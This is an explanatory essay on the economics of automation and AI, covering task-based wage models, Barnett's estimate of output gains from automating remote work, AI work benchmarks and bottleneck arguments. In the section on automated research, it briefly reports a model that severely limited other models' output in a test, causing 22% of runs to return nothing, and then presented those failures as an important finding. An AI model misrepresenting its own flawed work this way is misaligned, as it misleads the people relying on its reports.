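Suppose a machine could do either filing or cleaning for $14 an hour. If a filing clerk costs $20 an hour and a cleaner costs $11, a firm will buy the machine for filing and keep the cleaner. Cleaning becomes worth automating if the machine's cost falls below $11 or a minimum wage raises the cleaner's pay above $14. The manufacturers that bought more robots after minimum wage increases fit this explanation.

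If only the technical explanation is right, low-paid workers are safe until machines learn skills that nobody can write down. If cost matters too, they may lose their protection simply because machines get cheaper. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, automation first spreads outwards from middle-skill tasks and eventually takes over all the low-skill ones, at which point the lowest-paid workers lose most.

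In the model, the worst wage losses also come early. As machines get cheaper, the savings from using them grow faster and faster, and the productivity effect can eventually raise everyone's pay. But this result assumes that firms can buy as many machines as they like without driving up the price.

Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted their model to American wages since 1980. They estimate that if the cost of machines fell again by as much as it did between 1980 and 2016, inequality would rise by more than the first fall raised it. They treat AI as an improvement in machines' ability to do tasks that people still do, and find that it would increase inequality even more, because low-skill workers would lose while the most skilled continued to gain. However, they assume that machines have no particular advantage in the most complex tasks. That was reasonable for office software in 1980–2016 but is much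 more doubtful for AI, so their forecast for highly skilled workers is less reliable than their account of the past.

### Two kinds of clerk

Routine jobs became scarcer, but pay in them did not always fall. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by the tasks that remained after automation. They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over many routine tasks in both jobs, but pay and employment then moved in opposite directions.

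| United States | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, 1980 (adjusted for inflation) | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 (adjusted for inflation) | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in hourly pay | +39% | −13% |

For accounting clerks, computers took over the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work was mostly solving problems and making decisions, which requires training, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as calculating prices and checking stock against records. The remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can do, so more people could take the job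 and its pay fell.

This explanation relies on two assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. Expertise therefore limits who can do a job, which keeps its pay high. In a 2024 lecture on the same research, Autor and Thompson contrasted crossing guards, who earned a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both jobs involve directing traffic safely, but few people are qualified to be air traffic controllers. The second assumption is that each worker has to do every task in the job that machines don't do. If employers could give the hard part of accounting to one person and the easy part to another, expertise would protect only the person doing the hard part.

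Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They estimated how much expertise each task required from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation lost its easier tasks, its pay rose and its employment fell relative to other occupations. The reverse happened when it lost its harder tasks. This measure will miss difficult tasks that have plain descriptions, but the pattern held across many occupations.

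Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them, whatever the level of expertise. Automation can therefore reduce a job's pay in one way and its employment in another, so a single AI exposure score cannot capture both effects.

The 39% rise was in the average accounting clerk's pay between 1980 and 2018, so it doesn't mean that the people who were clerks in 1980 got a large raise. Some of them may have lost their jobs because they lacked the training for the harder work. If hours per worker stayed the same, the combined pay of all accounting clerks fell by about 5%, and it was shared among about a third fewer people. Inventory clerks' lower pay was a loss for those already in the job, but newcomers who would otherwise have earned even less may have gained.

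The changes in employment may have other causes. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became. The growth of large warehouses probably also increased the demand for workers to handle stock.

### Clerks and professionals

Clerks and professionals both do knowledge work, but many clerks were closer in pay and education to factory workers than to lawyers. Computers also affected the two groups very differently. Software that replaced bookkeepers' calculations gave managers better information. Office automation therefore moved income between groups of knowledge workers, and an average across all of them would hide much of the clerks' loss.

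Clerks' experience is a limited guide to what AI might do to professionals. In 2003, Autor and colleagues cited driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque as tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. Machines have since learned to do both from examples. Katz distinguishes traditional computing, which largely automates routine tasks, from AI, which could automate non-routine ones. Non-routine tasks supported graduates' pay while clerical jobs disappeared.

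The effect on professionals would still depend on which tasks AI takes. A lawyer could become more valuable if AI formatted documents, but could face more competition if AI let any assistant do legal research. Some professionals are also protected by licensing, which bookkeepers and telephone operators lacked. Reading scans is one of a radiologist's most expert tasks, so in Autor and Thompson's model, software that did all of it would open the job to less qualified people. In practice, licensing rules would still keep those people out.

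## An estimate of the gain from automating all remote work

Economists measured the effects of factory robots, dial telephones and office computers after each had taken over a limited set of tasks. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett tried to forecast how the American economy would change if machines could do all remote work. Barnett estimated that output could double even on pessimistic assumptions, and would more likely grow over tenfold. These results depend on how much of today's work is remote and on how easily remote work can replace the rest.

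### How much work is remote

Barnett started from a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in nearly 1,000 occupations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each task as remote or in-person, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of the tasks were remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Counting only the top three raised the figure to 18%.

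The best-known earlier estimate is higher. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used the same database to find which jobs people could do entirely from home during the pandemic. They relied on survey answers about working conditions, such as whether most people in the job worked outdoors every day or regularly dealt with violent people. They concluded that 37% of American jobs qualified, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. On average, these jobs therefore paid about 45% more than the others.

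Barnett suggests that the two estimates differ because they had different purposes. In a pandemic, a doctor's video appointment is an acceptable replacement for a visit to the clinic, though the care may be worse. Neither estimate measures what AI can do. Barnett assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any task that a person can do through a computer.

### The formula and its results

Barnett then used a standard formula for how an economy combines two inputs:

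Y = A × [a × R^r + (1 − a) × N^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of in-person work, which includes manual work and the physical parts of jobs such as surgery. A is the general level of technology, and a is the weight of remote work. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If R, N and A all start at 1, output also starts at 1, so every result is a multiple of today's output.

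The elasticity determines whether a kind of work becomes more or less important once machines make it cheap. Farming once made up most of many economies, but machines made food so cheap that agriculture is now 1–2% of American GDP. Power looms, by contrast, turned British textiles from a modest trade into a major industry during the Industrial Revolution. Remote work would shrink like farming if the elasticity were below 1 and expand like textiles if it were above 1.

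Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Barnett looked for indirect evidence, including from the 2020 lockdowns. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Millions of people had also stopped working, which could explain much of the fall. Barnett took this as a sign that remote work can easily replace in-person work. Fitting the formula to American data since 2008 gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Barnett warns that this exact number is unreliable.

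Barnett also used the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in, since many graduates work at a desk. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3. The true value may be closer to 4, because researchers seem to have published low estimates more often than high ones. Barnett chose 0.5 as a pessimistic lower limit, a value economists have used for the elasticity between food and all other goods. Other goods can't replace food for a hungry person, but people do buy better food as they get richer.

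For the final calculation, Barnett set a at 0.34, multiplied remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half of the displaced remote workers moved to in-person jobs. Output roughly doubled with an elasticity of 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Over a decade, the smaller gain would mean growth of about 7% a year, and the larger more than 25%. Barnett considers the larger gain more likely and does not rule out a hundredfold gain.

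The doubling depends heavily on workers changing jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited remote work can raise output to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its present level, if no one changes jobs. Moving half of the remote workers into in-person jobs raises this to about 1.9 times, so more than two-fifths of the gain comes from their move.

### The same formula for manual work

Barnett did not calculate the gain from automating in-person work, but the same formula can estimate it. Suppose that nobody changes jobs, and that either AI multiplies remote work by 100 or robots multiply in-person work by 10. The number for robots is smaller because firms can copy software but have to build every robot.

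With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). A hundredfold increase in remote work gives 1/(0.0034 + 0.66), or about 1.5. A tenfold increase in in-person work gives 1/(0.34 + 0.066), or about 2.5. The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Remote work × 100 | In-person work × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
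| 4 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 31 | 6.8 |

When the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, automating in-person work adds more, because it is the larger share and limits the gain from additional remote work. In the first row, doubling in-person work would add as much as multiplying remote work by 100. The two gains are about equal when the elasticity of substitution is 1, and at higher elasticities automating remote work adds far more.

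Remote work's lead at high elasticities comes entirely from the assumption that software multiplies faster. If robots could also multiply in-person work by 100, the last row would read 31 against 64. So the comparison depends partly on how many machines companies can build. If each digital worker or robot did as much as one person, multiplying remote work by 100 in the United States would take about 5 billion digital workers, and multiplying in-person work by 10 would take about a billion robots. Barnett estimates that 10 billion digital workers would need about 250 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, and that the industry could reach this capacity in the early 2030s. A billion robots that can do most physical jobs are much further away, because general-purpose robots still struggle with housework.

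The result also depends on the weight given to remote work. Barnett's 34% treats every task as equally valuable, but the weight in this formula should be remote work's share of income, and remote jobs pay better than average. With Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages and an elasticity of 0.5, automating remote work raises output to 1.8 times today's level and automating in-person work raises it to 1.9. The two gains would be equal at a share of about 48%. The 46% may be too high, since it counts whole jobs by the looser standards of the pandemic, but it shows that the advantage of in-person work in the first row depends heavily on the weight used.

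Job changes have the opposite effect. If half of the displaced workers switched to the other kind of work in each case, with the original 34% and an elasticity of 0.5, automating remote work would raise output to 1.9 and automating in-person work would raise it to 4.2. The second figure assumes that tens of millions of cleaners, drivers and builders could do office work as well as the people already doing it. An accountant can probably learn to stock shelves faster than a warehouse worker can learn accounting, so the second gain would be much harder to achieve.

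### Who would receive the gain

The formula also gives a rough idea of pay, if each kind of work earns what one more unit of it adds to output. If remote work increases a hundredfold and, again, nobody changes jobs, then with an elasticity of 0.5, pay for in-person work would more than double, because in-person work would be the scarce input, while pay for remote work would fall by more than 99%. With an elasticity of 10, pay would rise by about 41% for in-person work and fall by about 11% for remote work.

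Remote workers would lose the most with a low elasticity, which also produces the smallest gain in output. Workers as a whole, however, would do better in that case. Their total pay would rise by about 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 but only by about 23% with an elasticity of 10. With an elasticity of 10, output would be 31 times today's, but the owners of the digital workers would receive about 96% of all income.

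These figures are only illustrations. The formula leaves out buildings, land and ordinary machinery, and many displaced remote workers would look for in-person jobs before their pay fell by 99%. This would reduce pay in those jobs (the ripple effect) and spread the loss more widely.

### Does the lockdown evidence support a high elasticity?

The tenfold gain requires an elasticity well above 1, and the lockdowns are the main evidence for a value as high as 10. But most people who began working from home in 2020 kept doing the same kind of work. The lockdowns show that accounting at home can replace accounting at the office, but not whether more accounting can replace bricklaying, which is what Barnett's estimate depends on.

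The fall in GDP was also too small to reveal the elasticity. If the lockdowns cut in-person work by 10% and left remote work unchanged, the formula predicts a fall in output of 6.8% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.6% with an elasticity of 10. That difference is too small to detect in official statistics, particularly when governments were spending heavily to support the economy and nobody knew how much worse a video appointment was than an in-person one.

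Barnett accepts that GDP may instead have held up because a large share of work could already be done remotely, but argues that this would not change the conclusion, because AI could then automate a larger share of the economy. This is true only if the share is very large. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, output could grow tenfold only if at least 90% of all work were remote.

A high elasticity is harder to reconcile with the history of computing. Suppose that arithmetic made up 1% of all work in 1970 and that computers have since increased the amount of arithmetic done a millionfold. With an elasticity of 10, the formula implies that this alone would have made the economy about 6,000 times larger. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be about 1%. The price of calculation did fall almost to zero, but the economy has grown nowhere near 6,000-fold.

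Remote work is much broader than arithmetic, so it can replace other things in more ways. Good design can reduce the labour needed to build a house, and a video call can replace a flight. The elasticity of substitution for remote work could therefore be higher than for any single task within it, but there is no good evidence that it is as high as 10.

### An elasticity that falls as AI spreads

Another objection, raised in an online forum reply to Barnett, is that even if the elasticity is high today, it need not stay high when remote work grows a thousandfold. Today's value describes only small substitutions, but Barnett's formula holds it constant.

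The critic gave the example of an economy with two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Both use remote and in-person work, but accountants can easily replace one with the other and bricklayers hardly can. At first the economy looks flexible because accounting uses most of the remote work. As remote work becomes cheaper, both industries spend a growing share of their budgets on the in-person work they cannot replace. Each further drop in the cost of remote work then saves them less, and the elasticity for the whole economy falls, eventually below 1.

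The critic tried several versions of this model, all with an initial elasticity of about 10. In one, output still grew about fiftyfold, because most resources moved into accounting. In another, it stopped growing at about 2.3 times its initial level. The critic chose the numbers to show what could happen, not from data, so the model is not evidence that a real economy would stop growing at 2.3 times its initial level. But it does show that economists could not tell from today's elasticity, even if they measured it perfectly, whether output would double or grow fiftyfold.

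The critic also doubts that 0.5 is a safe lower limit. The figure for food comes from research on inflation in developing countries, where it seems to have been more assumed than measured. Studies of how industries buy supplies from one another often find values much closer to zero. If the elasticity were 0.25 and nobody changed jobs, a hundredfold increase in remote work would raise output by only 15%, while a tenfold increase in in-person work would raise it by 43%.

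Studies of supply chains usually measure what firms do over a few years. Over decades, firms can redesign their products and consumers can change what they buy, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. If it lies between 0.25 and 1, automating remote work could raise output by between 15% and almost 400%. The doubling is a reasonable middle estimate but not a minimum, and some growth models in which physical work limits the gain give much lower estimates.

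### The extra gain from automated research

Barnett's formula leaves out a gain specific to knowledge work. A better battery design can improve every battery that anyone makes, because using the design doesn't use it up, whereas a robot that welds a car door improves only that car. In the formula, doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. Barnett thinks the real economy does better, because a larger population makes more discoveries, which allow the same inputs to produce more. AIs doing research could speed up discovery in many fields, including AI.

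If new ideas now raise output by 1% a year and automated research tripled that rate, output would be about 22% higher after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and about 80% higher after thirty. If automated research raised the rate tenfold, output would more than double within ten years. Automating research therefore matters more than automating ordinary remote work only if it speeds up discovery enormously or has several decades to take effect.

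Barnett and Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation rather than from automating research. Much past growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, which does not require a new discovery each time. They also argued that a researcher's job involves so many skills that AI able to do all of it could do most other office jobs too. If so, the gains from automating millions of ordinary jobs would arrive at about the same time as the gains from automating research.

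The second argument is weaker for fields that need no laboratory. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes how the model of that name helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the previous best result was 240. The same model did much worse at planning an ordinary experiment. In a test described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

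AI could therefore transform mathematics well before it can replace a typical researcher. But a proof about prime numbers adds little to GDP by itself, and most discoveries that raise GDP substantially, such as new drugs and materials, need physical tests. Automated research could also help engineers design better robots, in which case some of the gain from automating manual work would come from automating knowledge work.

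### How much remote work AI can do now

Barnett's estimate assumes that machines can do all remote work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests how close they are by giving AI 240 real projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

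When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The usual problems were amateurish work, missing files and videos that stopped too early. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, the figure before a small correction. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

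The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to complete projects that take people longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If every attempt used the full amount, each successful project would cost about $950 including the failures, more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts probably cost less, but the client would also have to identify the one in six that was good enough. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, so it does not represent all remote work.

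AI does much better on another benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial managers, that together earn $3 trillion a year. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

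Newer models have kept improving on the same tasks. In the November 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. The ranking only shows how models compare with each other, so it does not update the 84.9%.

GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 85% of the tasks in GDPval but satisfied clients' standards on only 6% of those in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, written when the scores were 47% and 2.5%, attributes the difference mainly to how clearly the tasks are described. GDPval gives the model detailed instructions and all the files it needs, while a freelancer's client often leaves requirements unstated. GDPval also consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has far more video, 3D modelling and design. Patwardhan and colleagues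 excluded tasks from GDPval that depend on tacit knowledge or conversation with other people, and found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not mean that AI could replace whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone still has to work out what needs doing and combine the results.

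To get closer to real jobs, Epoch's staff tested AI on their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that the institute sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues note that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of this work. They had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and the institute now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two newest models still did not meet the employee standard.

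The need to check AI's work limits how much AI can multiply remote work. If checking and correcting took a tenth of the time the work used to take, the same people could produce at most ten times as much. Output would then grow less than fourfold instead of thirty-one-fold with an elasticity of 10, and by about 44% with an elasticity of 0.5.

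## Why gains may stall while physical work still needs people

Barnett's estimate that output would only double assumes that remote and in-person work are hard to swap for each other. Several economists have asked how far, under that assumption, the whole economy's output could rise before physical work ran short, and what would happen to pay on the way.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who works with AI researchers, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, tried to explain in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) why their fields disagree about how AI will affect economic growth. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, and many AI researchers expect the rest of the economy to speed up in the same way. Many economists expect AI to fit the pattern of the past two centuries, when growth stayed steady even as electricity and computers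 arrived.

### A ceiling on output

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector. This roughly matches the split between remote and in-person work, so surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical.

Knowledge work and physical work depend on each other. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball batter, who would still miss some pitches with a perfect brain because the arm can move only so fast. Similarly, each improvement in lesson plans helps a school less than the last if its teachers and classrooms stay the same.

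The formula has the same form as Barnett's:

Y = [0.2 × P^r + 0.8 × I^r]^(1/r), with r = −0.67

Y is total output, P is what the physical sector produces and I is what the intelligence sector produces. Because r is negative, I^r shrinks towards zero as I grows, and output comes to depend almost entirely on P. If P stays at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 4.4. Another tenfold increase in I lifts output to 8.7, and a third lifts it to 10.5. Output cannot rise above about 11, however large I becomes. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

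An r of −0.67 means an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement, so they borrowed this value from American manufacturing, where it describes how easily firms replace workers with equipment. They reason that equipment resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. The analogy is loose because much factory labour is manual.

Kording and Marinescu also did not estimate the weight of 0.2 on physical work, but chose it, along with the weight on physical equipment, to produce a particular path for wages. This weight makes the ceiling on output very high. By their formulas, output would level off at about 18 times its starting level if AI took over all intelligence work, everyone moved to physical jobs and AI then grew without limit. Saturation means that growth eventually stops, possibly after a very large gain.

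### Why pay can rise and then fall

In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the physical sector, so pay there determines what everyone earns. Automation pushes that pay up through the scale effect, a form of the productivity effect, because plentiful intelligence makes physical workers more productive. For example, better scheduling lets a building crew finish more houses. Automation also pushes pay down through the reallocation effect, a form of the ripple effect, because former office workers move into physical jobs and share the same trucks, tools and buildings, so each additional worker adds less.

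Kording and Marinescu first hold the amount of AI and physical equipment fixed and let AI take over more intelligence tasks. Early on, the scale effect outweighs the effect of people moving into physical work, so wages rise. Later, most of the gain from using AI has already arrived but people are still moving, so wages fall. Calculated from the baseline numbers, the wage peaks at about a third above its starting level when AI does roughly 30% of intelligence tasks, then falls to only about 7% above that level when AI does all of them.

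Other plausible numbers change this path. With a weight of 0.35 on physical work, wages rise throughout. They end far below their starting level with an elasticity of 0.9 and above it with an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling the stock of physical equipment raises the peak. The rise and fall is therefore a possibility to watch for rather than a forecast, particularly as two of the weights were picked to produce it.

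In the model, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of people work in physical jobs, so a rise in that share would be a warning sign. According to research that Kording and Marinescu cite, demand at American firms fell for jobs exposed to AI, but firms using AI grew faster than others. As a result, the share of workers in jobs such as food preparation was, if anything, declining. By this test, AI was not yet pushing wages down.

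The model also assumes that people can change sector at no cost, so a rise in the average wage could hide large losses among those who have to retrain.

### Faster AI and easier substitution

Kording and Marinescu then let the amount of AI grow while AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years.

| AI capital doubles every | Elasticity between the sectors | Wages during the five years | Wages afterwards |
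| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly | Level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly | Level off eventually |
| 24 months | 1.33 | Fall before automation is complete | Rise slowly, with no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.6, wages no longer fall even at the slower pace, because the growing supply of AI keeps making physical workers more productive. In the baseline, wages stop rising at about seven times their starting level, again because physical work has such a small weight.

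When the sectors are substitutes, customers can replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual ones, which lowers demand for the people who have moved into physical jobs. But output then has no ceiling, and further AI keeps raising it and eventually raises pay too. As with Barnett's formula, workers do better at first when the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, though output is lower.

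### When computers can do every essential task

Kording and Marinescu assume that people keep doing much of the physical work. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes instead that computers can eventually do all of it, using machines where a task needs a body. Restrepo, a Yale economist who co-authored the research on factory robots, also advises Anthropic on economic questions.

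He separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science, while supplementary work might include live performance, hospitality and crafts. In the long run computers take over all the bottleneck work, because growth would stop if any of it were left to a fixed number of people. People may keep doing some supplementary work, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

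From then on, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves:

wage = A × the computing power needed to replace the person

Suppose the computing power needed to replace an hour of a translator's work could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods. No employer would pay the translator more than $30 an hour, but competition would keep the wage from falling much below that. Supplementary workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their work too.

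Wages in this economy stop growing while output continues to rise with the supply of computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. The world's computers can perform about 10^21, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If their capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains of 8 billion people in 16 to 23 years. The comparison with brains is rough, because AI already does some office tasks with far less computing power than a brain has.

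Workers as a whole need not become poorer even if labour's share of income falls close to zero. Restrepo shows that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so employers competing for them must pay at least that much in total. The argument weakens if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy has made expensive. It also covers only total wages, so translators can lose while electricians gain.

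The effect on workers depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is working out how to automate a task, the computing power is already available when a solution is found, and the pay of those who did the task can drop suddenly. The largest drop comes when AI learns the last task that a group of workers could still do better, because they have no other such task to move to.

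### Physical work that nobody can automate

Restrepo's result changes if even one essential physical task can never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds such a task to the model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things that are easy for people, such as walking or picking up a cup, are much harder for machines than chess or algebra.

Bara presents this as dropping Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same computing power to automate, but Restrepo does not assume that. He allows some tasks to take vastly more than others, and needs only that the amount is never infinite. The labour share therefore stays above zero only if some essential task would take infinite computing power to automate, or if the supply of computing power stops growing.

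The share of income that workers keep depends on the elasticity. Bara sets the elasticity at 1, so workers in the physical tasks keep a fixed share, which is half in the numerical example. With an elasticity below 1 and unlimited computing power, the formula implies that they receive nearly all income. With an elasticity above 1, their share falls towards zero even though they can't be replaced.

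In Bara's example, computers can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, so the labour share stays at half for some 80 years. The 92 years result from a mistake, because Bara cites a world computing capacity of about 10^22 operations per second but treats it as the capacity per year, which is too low by a factor of about 30 million. Correcting this alone shortens the wait for physical automation to about six years. The example also has only half a million workers, and using a world workforce of 3.5 billion as well makes the wait about 50 years. The length of any delay is therefore unknown, and cheaper robots or better software could shorten it.

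### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without dividing work into physical and cognitive. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it. In knowledge work, computers do matrix calculations extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. The weak links may therefore lie inside knowledge work as well as outside it.

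Jones does not doubt the technology. He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, yet thinks its effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains. He and Tonetti calculate the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same:

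output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which means that doing more of one task is a poor replacement for doing less of another. They suppose that AI takes over tasks that account for half of workers' pay, or about a third of GDP. Even infinite productivity on those tasks would then raise output by less than 20%.

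The table applies the formula to three shares: software's share today, Jones and Tonetti's third of GDP, and 75%, about the share the intelligence sector earns at the start of Kording and Marinescu's baseline. The figures are multiples of today's output, calculated assuming that nobody changes jobs.

| Elasticity | 2% of GDP | 33% of GDP | 75% of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
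| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 64 |

The table shows most of the disagreement about a ceiling on gains. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, even though every elasticity is below 1 and every estimate assumes that machines do the chosen tasks perfectly. How much of the economy AI can reach matters as much as the elasticity.

History also suggests that growth depends on giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used. They found that this would have erased at least 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantity of labour and equipment doesn't explain. If the estimate is right, better AI for the same desk tasks would add little, and most of the gain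 would come from automating new tasks. But the estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks firms had automated in each year. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT reported, the yearly advantage of machines over people in the private business sector shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth and incomes, including the effect of AI that speeds up research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks,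 which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year.

Critics expect faster growth than even the fast case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports a maximum growth rate of 13% for 2040 in the version it discusses, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the disagreement largely to weak links.

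Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept that regulation or a preference for human service could keep large parts of the economy from being automated, but argue that the one-off gain on the way to the ceiling could still be massive. The table supports this claim if AI can do most of the economy's work and the elasticity is not very low. The gain is not massive if AI can do only a third of the work, measured by share of GDP, and the elasticity is the one Jones and Tonetti use.

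### Much better machines or slightly better ones

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not Charles Jones), uses bottlenecks to argue in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that workers should want AI to be far better than they are at the tasks it takes over.

Suppose a service costs $100 in wages, $50 of which pays for tasks a machine can do. If the machine costs $45, workers lose $50 and customers save only $5. If it costs $1, workers still lose $50, but customers save $49, so the productivity effect is much larger. The robots that firms bought only because the minimum wage rose were closer to the $45 machine.

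Benjamin Jones's main example is farming, which employed 80–90% of American workers in the eighteenth century. The average worker's income is now about 25 times higher, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shop work, which machines have improved much less than farming.

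This reasoning holds only if the elasticity is below 1, so that spending moves away from what machines make cheaply, and if some tasks can be done only by people. Benjamin Jones accepts that if machines did everything, as in Restrepo's model, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners, though he thinks this is far off.

The farming example leaves out how long the gain took to arrive. English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work, breaking machines and burning buildings. Places with other jobs had few riots or none. The labourers could not wait for the average income to grow, and neither could many modern workers with rent to pay. Farming also took more than a century to shrink, while Kording and Marinescu simulate automating all intelligence work in five years.

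### The evidence for a low elasticity

The best indirect evidence that the elasticity is low comes from computers. Today's chips have 50 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, according to Jones and Tonetti. If the elasticity were high, that share should have kept growing as computers became cheaper.

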